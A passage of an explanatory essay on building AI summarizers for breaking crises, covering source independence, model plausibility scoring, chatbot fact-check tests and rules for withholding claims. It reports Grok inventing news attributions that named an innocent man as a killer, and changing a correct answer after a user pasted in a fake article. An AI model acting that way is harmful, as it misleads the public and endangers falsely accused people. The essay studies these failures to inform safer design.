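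*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that shared mistakes cannot reveal copying from an accurate source, because there are no mistakes to share. The survey also warns that comparing sources in pairs can miss some patterns, such as several sources copying from one, or one source copying another that had itself copied a third. During a crisis, the original may be in a private group chat or on police radio, where the summarizer cannot access it, so ten posts that look independent may all come from that one source.

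Different wording alone no longer shows that sources are independent, so it is safer to look for positive signs, such as photographs from different angles or details that only one witness gives. But a system that assumes copying whenever it is unsure will undercount real witnesses, because hundreds of people who see a bridge fall may well write the same four words. One solution is to keep two counts, one that assumes the uncertain sources are copies and one that assumes they are independent. In the example, the system would then keep a range of 40 to 80 percent until it could determine what the resident had seen.

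Denials can depend on each other too. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a film reviewer who always gives the opposite of another reviewer's rating. The two votes cancel, even though the second carries no information about the films. Accounts that contradict whatever their political opponents post do the same thing, so their denials depend on what the opponents said and are not evidence about the bridge.

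### Comparing claims with outside data

Summarizers can also use evidence from seismometers, river gauges, power-outage maps and traffic sensors, which doesn't depend on rumors. Suppose a road sensor is still counting cars on the bridge at 6:20 pm, and that this reading is twenty times as likely if the bridge is standing as if it has collapsed. Despite the 5,000 posts, the odds of a collapse fall from 4:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17 percent.

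Data from past disasters can also help set the starting odds that a given kind of claim is true. Yao, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2025), in *MASH*, used a language model with web search to sort 59,607 posts about the 2024 hurricanes into true, false and unverifiable. It labeled 7 percent of the Reddit posts false and 18 percent of those from TikTok and YouTube. The false share peaked at around 40 percent while the storms struck and settled at around 20 percent afterward. On all three platforms, posts about deaths and injuries were the most strongly associated with falsehood.

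A summarizer should therefore probably give a death toll lower starting odds of being true than a report of a blocked road, and give a claim from the peak of the storm lower odds than one from the week after. The exact percentages are less useful because they are based on posts rather than distinct claims, so a popular falsehood counts many times. The model's verdicts also relied partly on articles that may have appeared days later.

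Douglas and colleagues built outside data into a summarizer, using earthquake estimates from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system. Soon after an earthquake, PAGER estimates how hard the ground shook in each area, how many people live there and how much damage to expect. For the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, it estimated that 82,000 people were in areas of severe shaking, where weak buildings would probably suffer heavy damage.

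The program passes each post and its local shaking estimate to a language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The model scores the post's plausibility from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning uncertain, and its own confidence from 0 to 100. The model's instructions allow a post to be plausible even when it contradicts the estimate.

The program runs each post through the model three times, at settings that make the model's answers more or less random, and averages the scores. Averaging steadies the score but hides disagreement between runs, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of an ambiguous claim. For example, scores of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, and so do three scores of 3. The three runs also share the model's blind spots, so they are not independent checks.

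The program then splits the posts at a plausibility of 3 and a confidence of 50, and writes a separate report from each of the four groups. Douglas and colleagues suggest these uses for the first hours of an emergency:

| Plausibility | Model's confidence | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Brief staff on the likely situation |
| High | Low | Monitor, or send someone to verify |
| Low | High | Check for a rumor or an unusual local event |
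| Low | Low | Leave until later |

The second column measures the model's confidence in its own score, not how confident the writer sounded. A hesitant post could therefore fall in the third group as easily as a confident one, though the paper's discussion in places describes that group as claims that people expressed confidently.

The evaluation measured how much the scores varied, not whether they were accurate. It measured variation as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of posts with each score. Entropy is zero if every post gets the same score and rises as the scores spread out. Plausibility scores for Napa reached 1.82 bits, and those for the other five earthquakes fell between 0.89 and 1.25. The older systems used for comparison treat all posts as equally plausible, so their entropy is zero and any scoring that varies beats them. A program that picked scores from 1 to 5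 at random would get about 2.32 bits, the highest value possible, and so would beat the model on this measure.

Confidence was less informative than plausibility because a large share of posts scored 100 percent. The researchers attributed this to the known tendency of language models to overstate their certainty. Some groups of posts did produce different reports. In the Fukushima data, the report on implausible posts with high confidence had an average similarity of 0.65 to the other reports, where 1 means the same content. For Chile, the same group scored 0.91, so separating out those posts changed little. Different reports would be an improvement only if the sorting were related to whether the posts were true.

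The size of the test is also uncertain. The paper's abstract mentions more than 200,000 posts, but the numbers in its results table add up to 28,681. The experiment used fixed shaking estimates for each earthquake. A live system would have to score the earliest posts before any estimate existed, then rescore them when the estimates changed.

A larger problem is that a true report may not match the expected damage. Douglas and colleagues give the best example. In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down a single high-rise in Bangkok, far from the epicenter, while the rest of the city had little structural damage. Regional damage estimates would have made the first posts about the tower look implausible, and a model might well have assigned high confidence to that judgment.

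Counting sources can catch such outliers. A plausibility score is best treated as starting odds, which witness reports can then overturn. Suppose the regional data put the odds of a tower collapse in Bangkok at 1 to 999, and each independent first-hand report is 30 times as likely if a tower has fallen. Three such reports bring the probability to about 96 percent. The program that Douglas and colleagues built could not have reached this figure because it scores each post alone, without counting witnesses.

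### How chatbots have judged breaking claims

Instead of counting sources, a designer could ask a language model with web search whether a claim is true. Users of X have been doing this with Grok since 2025. Chatbots used this way have accepted falsehoods and have also denied real events. A designer has to watch for both errors, because a more skeptical system accepts fewer falsehoods but may deny more real events.

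After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025, Grok named a man as the killer, described him as a registered Democrat from Utah, and attributed this to CNN and The New York Times. Neither had reported it. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, and The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* describes his shock at thousands of posts calling him the culprit. A mechanical check would have helped, because a program can open the article that an answer cites and look for the claim. If the name is missing, the citation adds no support.

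That check would not have caught the false claim about Crabtree, because the article about him existed. According to Information Age's reconstruction, a user asked Grok for the real name of the Bondi hero, and Grok correctly gave Ahmed's. A second user then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok changed its answer. The new answer reported 4 dead and 11 injured, when 15 people had died and 42 had gone to hospital. Grok had treated a stranger's text as evidence and given it more weight than better reports. A live summarizer constantly faces the same problem, because strangers write nearly everything it reads.

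Grok's errors about fake video were less consistent. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated clip of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew 6.8 million views. DFRLab collected 312 of Grok's replies to people who asked about it. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Before a community note appeared on the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies confirmed that the clip showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still occasionally called the footage real.

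Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer has limited benefit. If a model is wrong at random 31 percent of the time, a majority of three answers will still be wrong about 23 percent of the time. More runs would reduce this further, but only if the errors are random. For another AI-generated clip, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok supported its mistaken answer with accurate reports of the war from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. The strikes were real, so the clip seemed plausible. The earthquake scores have the same weakness, because evidence that an event is possible, or even that it happened, cannot show that a particular clip depicts it.

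Chatbots also made the opposite error in the same crises, denying things that were true. Grok called authentic video of Kirk's shooting a "meme edit" and added that he was "fine and active as ever", according to The Star. A day after his death, the X account of another chatbot, Perplexity, posted that he was still alive. After the Bondi attack, the news agency AFP found that Grok had described the verified clip of Ahmed disarming the gunman as "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree". Grok also misidentified another scene from the attack as one from a cyclone earlier that year. It labeled a genuine photograph of a bloodied survivor fake or staged, and people shared that answer as proof that he was an actor.

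ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) collects errors Grok made about images and videos during the war that began on 28 February 2026. Grok attributed real footage of the aftermath of a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and said photographs of the victims' graves were from Jakarta. It also treated fake footage as real. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of falling missiles, it said the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza.

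Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok's guess about what a picture shows depends partly on the wording of the question. If so, a summarizer that gives a model a clip together with its caption makes the model's description more likely to match the caption. Mahadevan recommends asking only for what is visible, such as signs, uniforms or license plates. The summarizer could request that description without the caption, then compare the two.

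Asking a model to reconsider can also help. In the Bondi case, Grok recognized the supposed cyclone footage as footage of the attack only after a user pressed it to look again. But user pressure also led it to accept the Crabtree claim. A second pass should therefore have the model recheck the sources it already has, without suggesting an answer.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

These cases became news because they were bad, so we can't tell from them how often chatbots get breaking claims right. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a better idea. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions for each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed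 a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six leading chatbots in July 2026.

The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it began by giving the right answer or challenging the false premise, accurately examined the premise or its sourcing, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots sometimes did the tracing described above. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to originate with Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

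AI summaries above search results failed to challenge the false story more often than a page of ordinary search links did, while chatbots failed less often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare ones and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The poor results still matter to designers of crisis summaries, because what they are building is closer to these short, standalone texts than to a chatbot's answers.

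Chatbots seem to have improved. When NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 of them in June 2025, they debunked the falsehood in 198 of 330 responses (60 percent), repeated it in 94 and gave no answer in 38. The 2026 test used different stories and scoring, so the rise from 60 to about 75 percent is only a rough measure of the improvement.

A summarizer needs to keep "not enough evidence" as a possible result. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers chatbots gave in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18 to 35 percent, while refusals fell from 31 percent to none. That means debunks rose from 51 to 65 percent. The chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining to answer, which made them right more often but also wrong more often. Grok did decline to judge in one case DFRLab examined, the claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel.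 In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a trial closer to the conditions of breaking news. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it, then asked again afterward. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before the article appeared and six after. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as being from Tel Aviv. Some models corrected their answers by citing the new article, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real. The charity does not report how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

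Google replied that the trial used outdated models through a developer interface, and that its consumer website debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. OpenAI said that the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT, and that links to posts were a poor substitute for the image files. These are fair points about what the public sees, but they matter less for summarizers, whose builders would normally use the developer interface and might well keep an older model because it is cheap.

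Neither test included many true claims. NPR asked only about false stories, and most of the claims Full Fact had chosen to check were false. A chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have passed the NPR test, but it would also have denied Kirk's death and the Bondi attack. NPR also ran its test after NewsGuard had written a fact check for every story. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those conditions are usual in the first hour of a crisis, so the three-quarters figure is probably too optimistic for a live summarizer.

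### Official sources and flooded streams

The counting method treats an official statement as one source, usually a well-placed one, rather than as automatically true. Its weight depends on how the official came to know. A mayor who announces that the bridge has collapsed may have inspected it or may only have seen the driver's photograph, in which case the announcement doesn't add to the count. Chile's authorities at first ignored a tsunami that residents could see, and Hamburg's police helped spread one of the rumors about the G20 protests. Both could have made these mistakes without lying, because officials are also short of information during a crisis and people expect them to speak anyway.

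Claims from officials who are parties to the event need more caution. After Russia shelled the monastery in June 2026, outlets and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. These outlets may all be repeating one government's position, so together they count as one source with a reason to mislead. A government's admission that its own missile hit a school is stronger evidence than an accusation against an enemy, because the admission goes against the government's interests.

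The system first has to know which accounts are official. DFRLab found that Grok contradicted itself about an account named Daily Iran Military, calling it the official account of Iran's military in some responses and unofficial in others. The account's profile had a paid blue check and a label marking it as commentary. A list of real government and emergency accounts that people compile and check before a crisis would be more reliable than a model's guess from a name and a badge. Websites need the same care because, as Lawfare describes, foreign propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media.

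Some people now deliberately post false reports of crises. Lead Stories' *AI-Generated Earthquake Posts About Various U.S. States Causing Tremors Online* (2026) describes Facebook pages with names like Life In Indiana and Life In Kentucky that posted maps of supposed tremors. The captions followed a template, with each state's name and cities filled in. They mentioned rattling windows in random pockets of the state, as though many witnesses had come forward. Some also noted that officials had not confirmed a statewide event, so a summarizer that treated careful wording as a sign of honesty would have rated them as more credible.

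The method in this case was crude enough to detect, because the Indiana and Kentucky captions become nearly identical when a program replaces every place name with a blank. Comparing the text would find no match, though, if a language model had worded each caption differently. Seismic data offer an even simpler test, because instruments will record any earthquake that people feel across a whole state.

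To guard against a flood of posts from unknown accounts, a system can limit the combined weight it gives them. It might treat any number of accounts with no history as at most one source until something else supports their claim, such as a sensor reading or a photograph that someone has matched to the place. However, a real witness may have joined the platform that morning, so the limit would also delay recognition of true reports. The delay would be longest in places where few people use the platform.

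Manipulators can also try to discredit true claims. AFP reports that users circulated an AI-made image of someone painting fake blood on the Bondi survivor's face to support the story that he was an actor. Others insisted that the video of Kirk's shooting was AI-generated, although the digital forensics expert Hany Farid analyzed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering. A summarizer should therefore trace denials to their origin as carefully as assertions, and count a thousand posts citing one fake image as one denial at most. It can often also check claims about bridges and earthquakes against instrument readings. No instrument records who fired a gun, so support for a suspect's name depends entirely on how many people were in a position to know.

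## Withholding unverified claims

Newsrooms had to decide whether to name suspects and victims long before automated summarizers existed, and they usually leave the name out. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, asks reporters in its code of ethics to consider the implications of identifying suspects before they face charges. Under Britain's Broadcasting Code, broadcasters should take care not to name the dead until it is clear that the next of kin know, unless they have a good reason.

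These rules sometimes keep accurate information from the public. In 1996 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the FBI suspected Richard Jewell, the security guard who had found a bomb at the Atlanta Olympics. The report was accurate, but Jewell was innocent. A summarizer that withholds a claim acts like an editor who waits for charges before naming a suspect. Such an editor would never have named Jewell, because prosecutors never charged him.

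### What a summary adds to a fringe claim

A summary can bring a post's claims to people who would never have seen the post, and it carries the platform's name instead of a stranger's. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* points out that the prominence companies give to AI summaries implies that the text is reliable, even if a disclaimer tells readers to check it. Even a summary that casts doubt on a rumor repeats it, and repetition makes a claim more believable. Spiro and Starbird, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, trace this "illusory truth effect" to research from the 1970s.

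Reporters worried about this before AI summaries existed. *The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) draws on interviews with 50 people who knew the news business well and focuses on coverage of trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. It reports that even critical coverage could make a fringe group more visible, increase the harassment of its targets and encourage others to copy its tactics. This evidence is testimony from people in the trade and does not measure what readers came to believe. It also concerns people who wanted attention, which describes the people behind the Facebook pages that invented earthquakes in Indiana and Kentucky, but not a frightened resident who wrongly reports a fallen bridge.

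Phillips recommends asking whether a story has reached a "tipping point", meaning it has spread beyond the community where it began. Before that point, reporting the story may spread it further. Post volume is a poor test because many accounts pasting the same caption at once, as in the false Tel Aviv story, can all belong to one small group. A program could instead check whether accounts that rarely interact have repeated the claim.

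For plainly false stories, one of the people Phillips interviewed suggested also asking whether readers would learn something from the debunking, whether they could do anything about it, and whether correcting the falsehood for some readers is worth the risk of entrenching it for others. If the story has not reached the tipping point and every other answer is no, Phillips advises leaving it alone for now. In a disaster, readers can often act on a correction. For example, a family that hears that a shelter is not checking immigration papers can go there.

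Donovan and boyd, in *Stop the Presses?*, use the term "strategic silence" for leaving something out of the news for the public good. Their examples are US coverage of suicide and of white violence. Editors omit details of a suicide, usually true ones, because readers might imitate the act. A crisis summarizer can also have good reason to withhold true claims. In November 2015, Brussels police hunting suspects after the Paris attacks asked residents not to post about their operations, and many people posted pictures of cats instead. A summarizer that kept reporting officers' locations would have undone that effort.

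The case for withholding is strongest when a correction cannot repair the harm. If a summary wrongly reports that a road is closed, a correction an hour later is enough for most readers, though some will have lost time. A correction does much less for an innocent person whom strangers have already threatened. The accusation against Sunil Tripathi proved false within hours, but his family had spent the night watching thousands of people call him a bomber. Very few readers are needed to cause this kind of harm, so a warning that nearly everyone heeds may still fail to prevent it.

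### What silence costs

Seven in ten resolved rumors proved true. If other unverified claims are similar, withholding all of them would mostly keep out true ones. People at the scene may also be the only early source of information, as they were when the tsunami reached Iloca and Duao in Chile.

Officials sometimes know the truth and have a reason to hide it. For about a month during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day. Independent scientists who studied video of the broken well in May thought the figure was far too low, and government scientists later concluded that the flow had started at about 62,000 barrels a day. BP, which owned the well, agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to obstructing a congressional inquiry into the size of the leak. A summarizer that accepted only official figures would have understated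 the flow about twelvefold while better estimates were already circulating.

The same spill also produced false rumors that the sea floor was about to collapse. In *Returning to Rumoring*, a set of slides for crisis communicators, Starbird describes how locals posted photographs and first-hand accounts of oiled beaches and wildlife, while activists, bots and foreign propaganda sites helped spread rumors. Distrust of officials was a good reason to look at the locals' evidence, but it didn't make the sea floor rumor more credible. A summarizer that judged each claim on its own evidence could have reported the photographs and left out the rumor.

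Silence can also leave room for rumors. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in 1966 that informal talk surges when timely official information is missing. Starbird's account of the oil spill fits this argument. News coverage at first drew attention to the spill but also helped limit rumors, and over time activists and locals became central to spreading them. This is one researcher's interpretation of a single long disaster, with no comparison case in which the press stayed silent.

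In a more recent case, the lack of an official name for a suspect probably helped a false one spread, but releasing the real name did not end the riots that followed. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northern England. Police gave his age and said he had been born in Cardiff, but did not name him because he was a minor. People online circulated a false name and said he was an asylum seeker. Police said the name was wrong, yet the next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in the town. A judge let the press name the real suspect on 1 August, and some of the worst riots came in other towns that weekend.

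A reader who finds nothing in the summary may search elsewhere and find something worse. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, called a search phrase with no good natural results a "data void". In *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd explains that manipulators can easily control the results for such a phrase. A false name invented during an attack is an almost perfect data void, because no reliable page has mentioned it in connection with the attack. The people Phillips interviewed similarly worried that if they did not cover a story, somebody who understood it less would.

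*Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (Phillips, 2024) revisited the argument six years later. News coverage no longer shaped public discussion as it once had, because millions of people got their information from platforms such as TikTok. Some outlets had also become so careful about repeating Donald Trump's false claims that many people did not know he was making them, although they still circulated widely among his supporters.

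On a social network, a rumor may appear just below a summary that omits it. Withholding the rumor protects only readers who would otherwise have learned of it from the summary, and it deprives those same readers of the claim if it is true. The benefit is therefore greatest when the claim is obscure and the summary is widely read, and small once everyone is discussing the claim.

### One claim, a class of claims or every summary

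A system can withhold individual claims that have a low support level. This loses the least information, but it relies on an estimate of support that is least reliable in the first hour and that manipulators can inflate with fake witnesses.

A summarizer can instead withhold a whole class of claims, however well supported they are. Designers can write such a rule before any crisis, when nobody knows whom it will favor. The rule might cover the names of suspects, the names of the dead and the positions of police during a siege. It should withhold a suspect's name until the program has opened and read an official statement giving that name, because the false names in Boston and Bend both came with an invented attribution to police. The Jewell case is an argument for waiting even longer, until there are charges.

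Class rules are easy to write too broadly or too narrowly. A ban on all names would have kept out the name of Ahmed al Ahmed, who disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach, and would hamper families looking for missing relatives. A rule that covers only names would let through "the chemistry teacher who drives the blue van", which identifies a man to everyone in his town. The rule should cover any detail that lets readers work out who someone is. Phillips similarly advises leaving out unnecessary identifying details about victims of harassment, and asking the victims, and ideally their friends and family, what they are comfortable making public.

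The bluntest option is to stop producing summaries. Apple did this for all news and entertainment apps in January 2025, when it switched off a feature that used AI to condense notifications on its phones, tablets and computers. The BBC had complained in December 2024 that a summary of BBC News alerts falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January Apple first promised to make the AI's role clearer, which critics thought inadequate, and then switched the summaries off. It kept summaries for other apps but displayed them in italics. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

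No summarizer could meet that standard, but Apple restored its news summaries anyway, in a test version of its software in mid-2025 and for everyone with iOS 26 that September. When users turn them on, they first see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information," according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Each summary is now also labeled as written by Apple's AI.

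It is less clear whether the summaries became more accurate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to notice about one error a week and could not recall any since the feature returned, but this evidence comes from one person's phone. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still reported "strange news snippets" during the test period.

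A later test found that Apple's model still filled in details its source text had left open. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. The model invented an association in 15 percent of them, and 72 percent of those inventions followed a stereotype. The scenarios were artificial, so the result does not give an error rate for real news alerts. But a summary of an attack with the same kind of error could present a bystander as a suspect, even if every source post was careful.

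Apple could suspend its summaries without depriving readers of much, because the original alerts from the BBC and others still arrived. A summarizer of raw posts has no such fallback. If X switched off its stories during an attack, readers would have only the trending posts behind them. Suspension still makes sense when the system is producing errors that its builders can't isolate, or when fake accounts have swamped the stream. The page should then show when the summaries were suspended, so that readers don't mistake an old one for the latest news, and link to the emergency services.

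### Answering a question about a withheld claim

Many readers will ask about rumors that the summary leaves out. Suppose someone has seen posts about a second gunman at a railway station and asks whether they are true. The system has found no first-hand report and estimates a 20 percent chance that the posts are true.

If the summarizer answers "No, there is no second gunman", it will be wrong in one in five such cases, and somebody may walk into the station as a result. A denial is also a claim and needs evidence, such as a police statement that officers have searched the building. Grok issued a denial without evidence when it told people that Charlie Kirk was alive.

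Ignoring the question is not much better, because readers may take silence as a denial, as ignorance or as a sign that the platform is hiding something. A more useful answer would be: "Some posts say so. As of 3:40 pm, no first-hand report or police statement supports this. Police have not ruled it out and are asking people to stay away from the station." This gives the state of the evidence and the time, and tells readers what to do whether or not the claim is true.

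Such an answer also spreads the rumor less than a summary would, because the person asking has already heard it. The system can therefore answer questions about a claim that it keeps out of the summary. It should avoid adding details that the person didn't mention, and its reply should make sense on its own, since people will post screenshots of it.

Questions about whether a particular person is the suspect need a stricter rule. If a system answers "no" for most names and "I can't discuss that" for one, users can find the name it is protecting by trying several. It should give the same answer for every name, for example that police have not named a suspect and that it does not discuss names until they do. The exception is someone whom police or another well-placed source has publicly cleared. Repeating that to a user who asks helps the accused and reveals nothing new.

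The summary can also disclose that something is missing. *The Whitespace Press* (Culture Digitally, 2017) argues that the press should create and make visible the absences that come with listening. The essay is about journalism and democracy, not disasters, but the idea applies easily to crisis summaries. A line such as "This summary leaves out suspects' names until police release them" tells readers that the omission is deliberate without repeating any rumor. After Southport, a summary could have added what police had already said, that the suspect was 17 and born in Cardiff and that the name circulating online was wrong. People searching for information would then have found something accurate.

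### Who can order a claim withheld

So far, the company that runs the summarizer has decided whether to withhold unverified claims. Governments also want to influence that decision during emergencies, and the European Union has gone further than most in writing such a role into law.

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require very large platforms and search engines, including X, to act in a crisis. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can act only if the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, recommends it. It can then require a platform to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, take measures against that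 contribution and report on them.

Under Article 36, the Commission could require X to address the risk from its AI stories during a war, but X would choose the specific measures, and the Commission could not order it to remove a particular claim. The Commission must publish its decision and limit the required actions to three months. It can extend that period by up to three months, though the article is unclear on whether it can do so more than once. The procedure is too slow for the first hour of an attack, and a single shooting or a local flood might not meet the article's definition of a crisis.

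The 2022 draft was much broader. The Commission proposed the mechanism late in the negotiations, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and 38 civil society groups objected. The digital rights group Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned of "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression". Critics objected that the Commission could declare a crisis by itself, that the definition of a crisis was vague and that the measures had no time limit. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* says the final text resolved the first objection and partly resolved the third. The definition is still vague. It covers threats as well as harm that has already happened, and the preamble even mentions "emerging conflicts". Platforms may also have less freedom to choose their measures in practice, because the Commission monitors the measures and can order a review.

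Article 48 adds voluntary crisis protocols, in which platforms agree in advance on steps such as prominently displaying information from public authorities. DSA Observatory asks who decides which other bodies count as reliable, since the article does not specify this. Summarizers face the same problem here as in the Deepwater Horizon case. A rule that puts official information first helps when officials are honest and know more than the public, but does harm when they are hiding something. A designer can show the official statement without removing evidence against it, and should treat these as separate decisions.

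Both articles are in force, and the EU is adding to them. In November 2025 the Commission announced plans for an incident and crisis protocol that would help EU and national authorities coordinate faster, according to Jahangir (2025) in *EU’s Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination with Tech Firms Over Enforcement*. The protocol mainly targets election interference and cross-border disinformation campaigns. The Commission was still preparing it in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. In its *Annual Work Plan*, which runs to the end of 2026, the European Board for Digital Services also offers to help national regulators set up their own incident protocols.

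The objections have also continued, and some now come from the political right. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argued that the wider program containing the protocol could insulate EU institutions from dissent and turn public discussion into a "managed information space".

Britain's rules are narrower. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a minister who reasonably believes there is a threat to public safety, public health or national security can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make platforms publish a statement of what they are doing about it. Platforms do not have to remove anything under this power. In June 2025, after the Southport riots, Ofcom proposed that some platforms also prepare crisis protocols and review their performance afterward, and that large ones keep a direct channel open for police. It planned to make final decisions in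 2026. The proposal covers surges of illegal content and content harmful to children, so it would not apply to a false but lawful report of a collapsed bridge.

Most requests to withhold a claim will probably come informally, through a call from a police press office or a message from a ministry. The company needs to decide beforehand who can accept a request, on what grounds, and how long the claim can be withheld. Withholding a claim is justified to protect officers during a siege, but not to spare an agency embarrassment. A public log of these requests, released once the danger has passed, would let outsiders see which reason was more common.

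## Waiting before reporting a claim

A summarizer that delays a claim instead of withholding it outright needs a rule for when to decide whether to report it. The rule can set a fixed time, such as 30 minutes after the claim first appears, or a condition, such as a second independent source or a statement from the agency in charge.

In the bridge example, a driver reported the collapse at 6:04 pm and a resident reported it at 6:09, but a road sensor was still counting cars at 6:20. A program that waited for two witnesses would have published at 6:09, eleven minutes before the sensor reading made a collapse seem unlikely. A program that waited 30 minutes after the first report would have had the sensor reading before it published. But if the bridge had fallen, that program would have warned drivers 25 minutes later than the first one.

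A program can hold a claim for a fixed time or until a condition is met, such as a report from a second witness. Manipulators can meet that condition by inventing a witness, whereas they have no way to shorten a fixed wait. However, a fixed wait delays a well-supported claim for as long as one based only on a pasted caption. The program can combine the two rules by waiting a short minimum time for checks and then holding the claim until the condition is met. Because the condition may never be met, the program also needs a deadline.

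A summarizer that publishes a claim because half an hour has passed without a denial is treating the lack of an answer as support. The evidence on how rumors resolve suggests that it should treat the lack of an answer as a reason to doubt the claim.

### What a lack of confirmation means

In the threads that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, true rumors took a median of about 2 hours to resolve and false ones about 14 hours. So the longer a rumor stays unresolved, the more likely it is to be false.

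A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose 70 percent of rumors are true, as among the resolved ones in that study, and each kind resolves at a constant rate. Half of the remaining true rumors then resolve every 2 hours, and half of the remaining false ones every 14. After t hours:

P(true | unresolved) = 0.7·2^(−t/2) / [0.7·2^(−t/2) + 0.3·2^(−t/14)]

For 100 rumors, the formula gives these figures:

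| Time without an answer | True rumors still unresolved | False rumors still unresolved | Chance that an unresolved rumor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 62 | 30 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 35 | 27 | 56% |
| 5 hours | 12 | 23 | 35% |
| 14 hours | 0.5 | 15 | 4% |

The odds that a rumor is true halve for every 2 hours and 20 minutes it stays unresolved. A program could multiply its support level by this factor, along with the other evidence, but only if the assumptions hold, and some of them are weak.

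The most serious problem is that the formula leaves out rumors that are never resolved, which made up almost a third of the threads. Of every 100 rumors, about 48 are true and get resolved, 21 are false and get resolved, and 31 are never resolved. After 14 hours, about 42 are unresolved, including those 31. The chance that an unresolved rumor is true is then 1 percent if all 31 are false, but 53 percent if 70 percent of them are true. The 4 percent in the table therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the 31 are true, which nobody knows. The figure for 2 hours varies less, but it still ranges from 33 to 62 percent under the same two assumptions.

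The medians are also uncertain because they come from only 129 threads. If both kinds of rumor really take twice as long, the chance falls to 56 percent after 4 hours instead of 2. If only the true ones take twice as long, the chance after 5 hours is 56 percent instead of 35.

The assumption of constant rates causes less error. Zubiaga and colleagues found that the vast majority of true rumors resolved within 5 hours, and the formula predicts 82 percent. Many false rumors took 15 to 20 hours, which suggests that few resolve early. Even if none resolved in the first 5 hours, the chance that a claim still unresolved at that point is true would be 29 percent, close to the formula's 35 percent.

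Events differ much more. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) released outcomes for a larger set of threads from the same nine events. The last column below applies the formula to each of the five crises, using that crisis's share of true rumors but the same medians throughout.

| Event | True | False | Unverified | True share of resolved | Chance true after 2 hours unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
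| Ottawa shooting | 329 | 72 | 69 | 82% | 72% |
| Sydney siege | 382 | 86 | 54 | 82% | 71% |
| Charlie Hebdo attack | 193 | 116 | 149 | 62% | 48% |
| Germanwings crash | 94 | 111 | 33 | 46% | 32% |
| Ferguson unrest | 10 | 8 | 266 | too few | too few |

After two hours without being confirmed or debunked, a rumor in Ottawa would still have been more likely to be true than a new rumor about the Germanwings crash. In Ferguson, 94 percent of rumor threads stayed unverified, so a lack of confirmation was almost no evidence about whether any single rumor was true.

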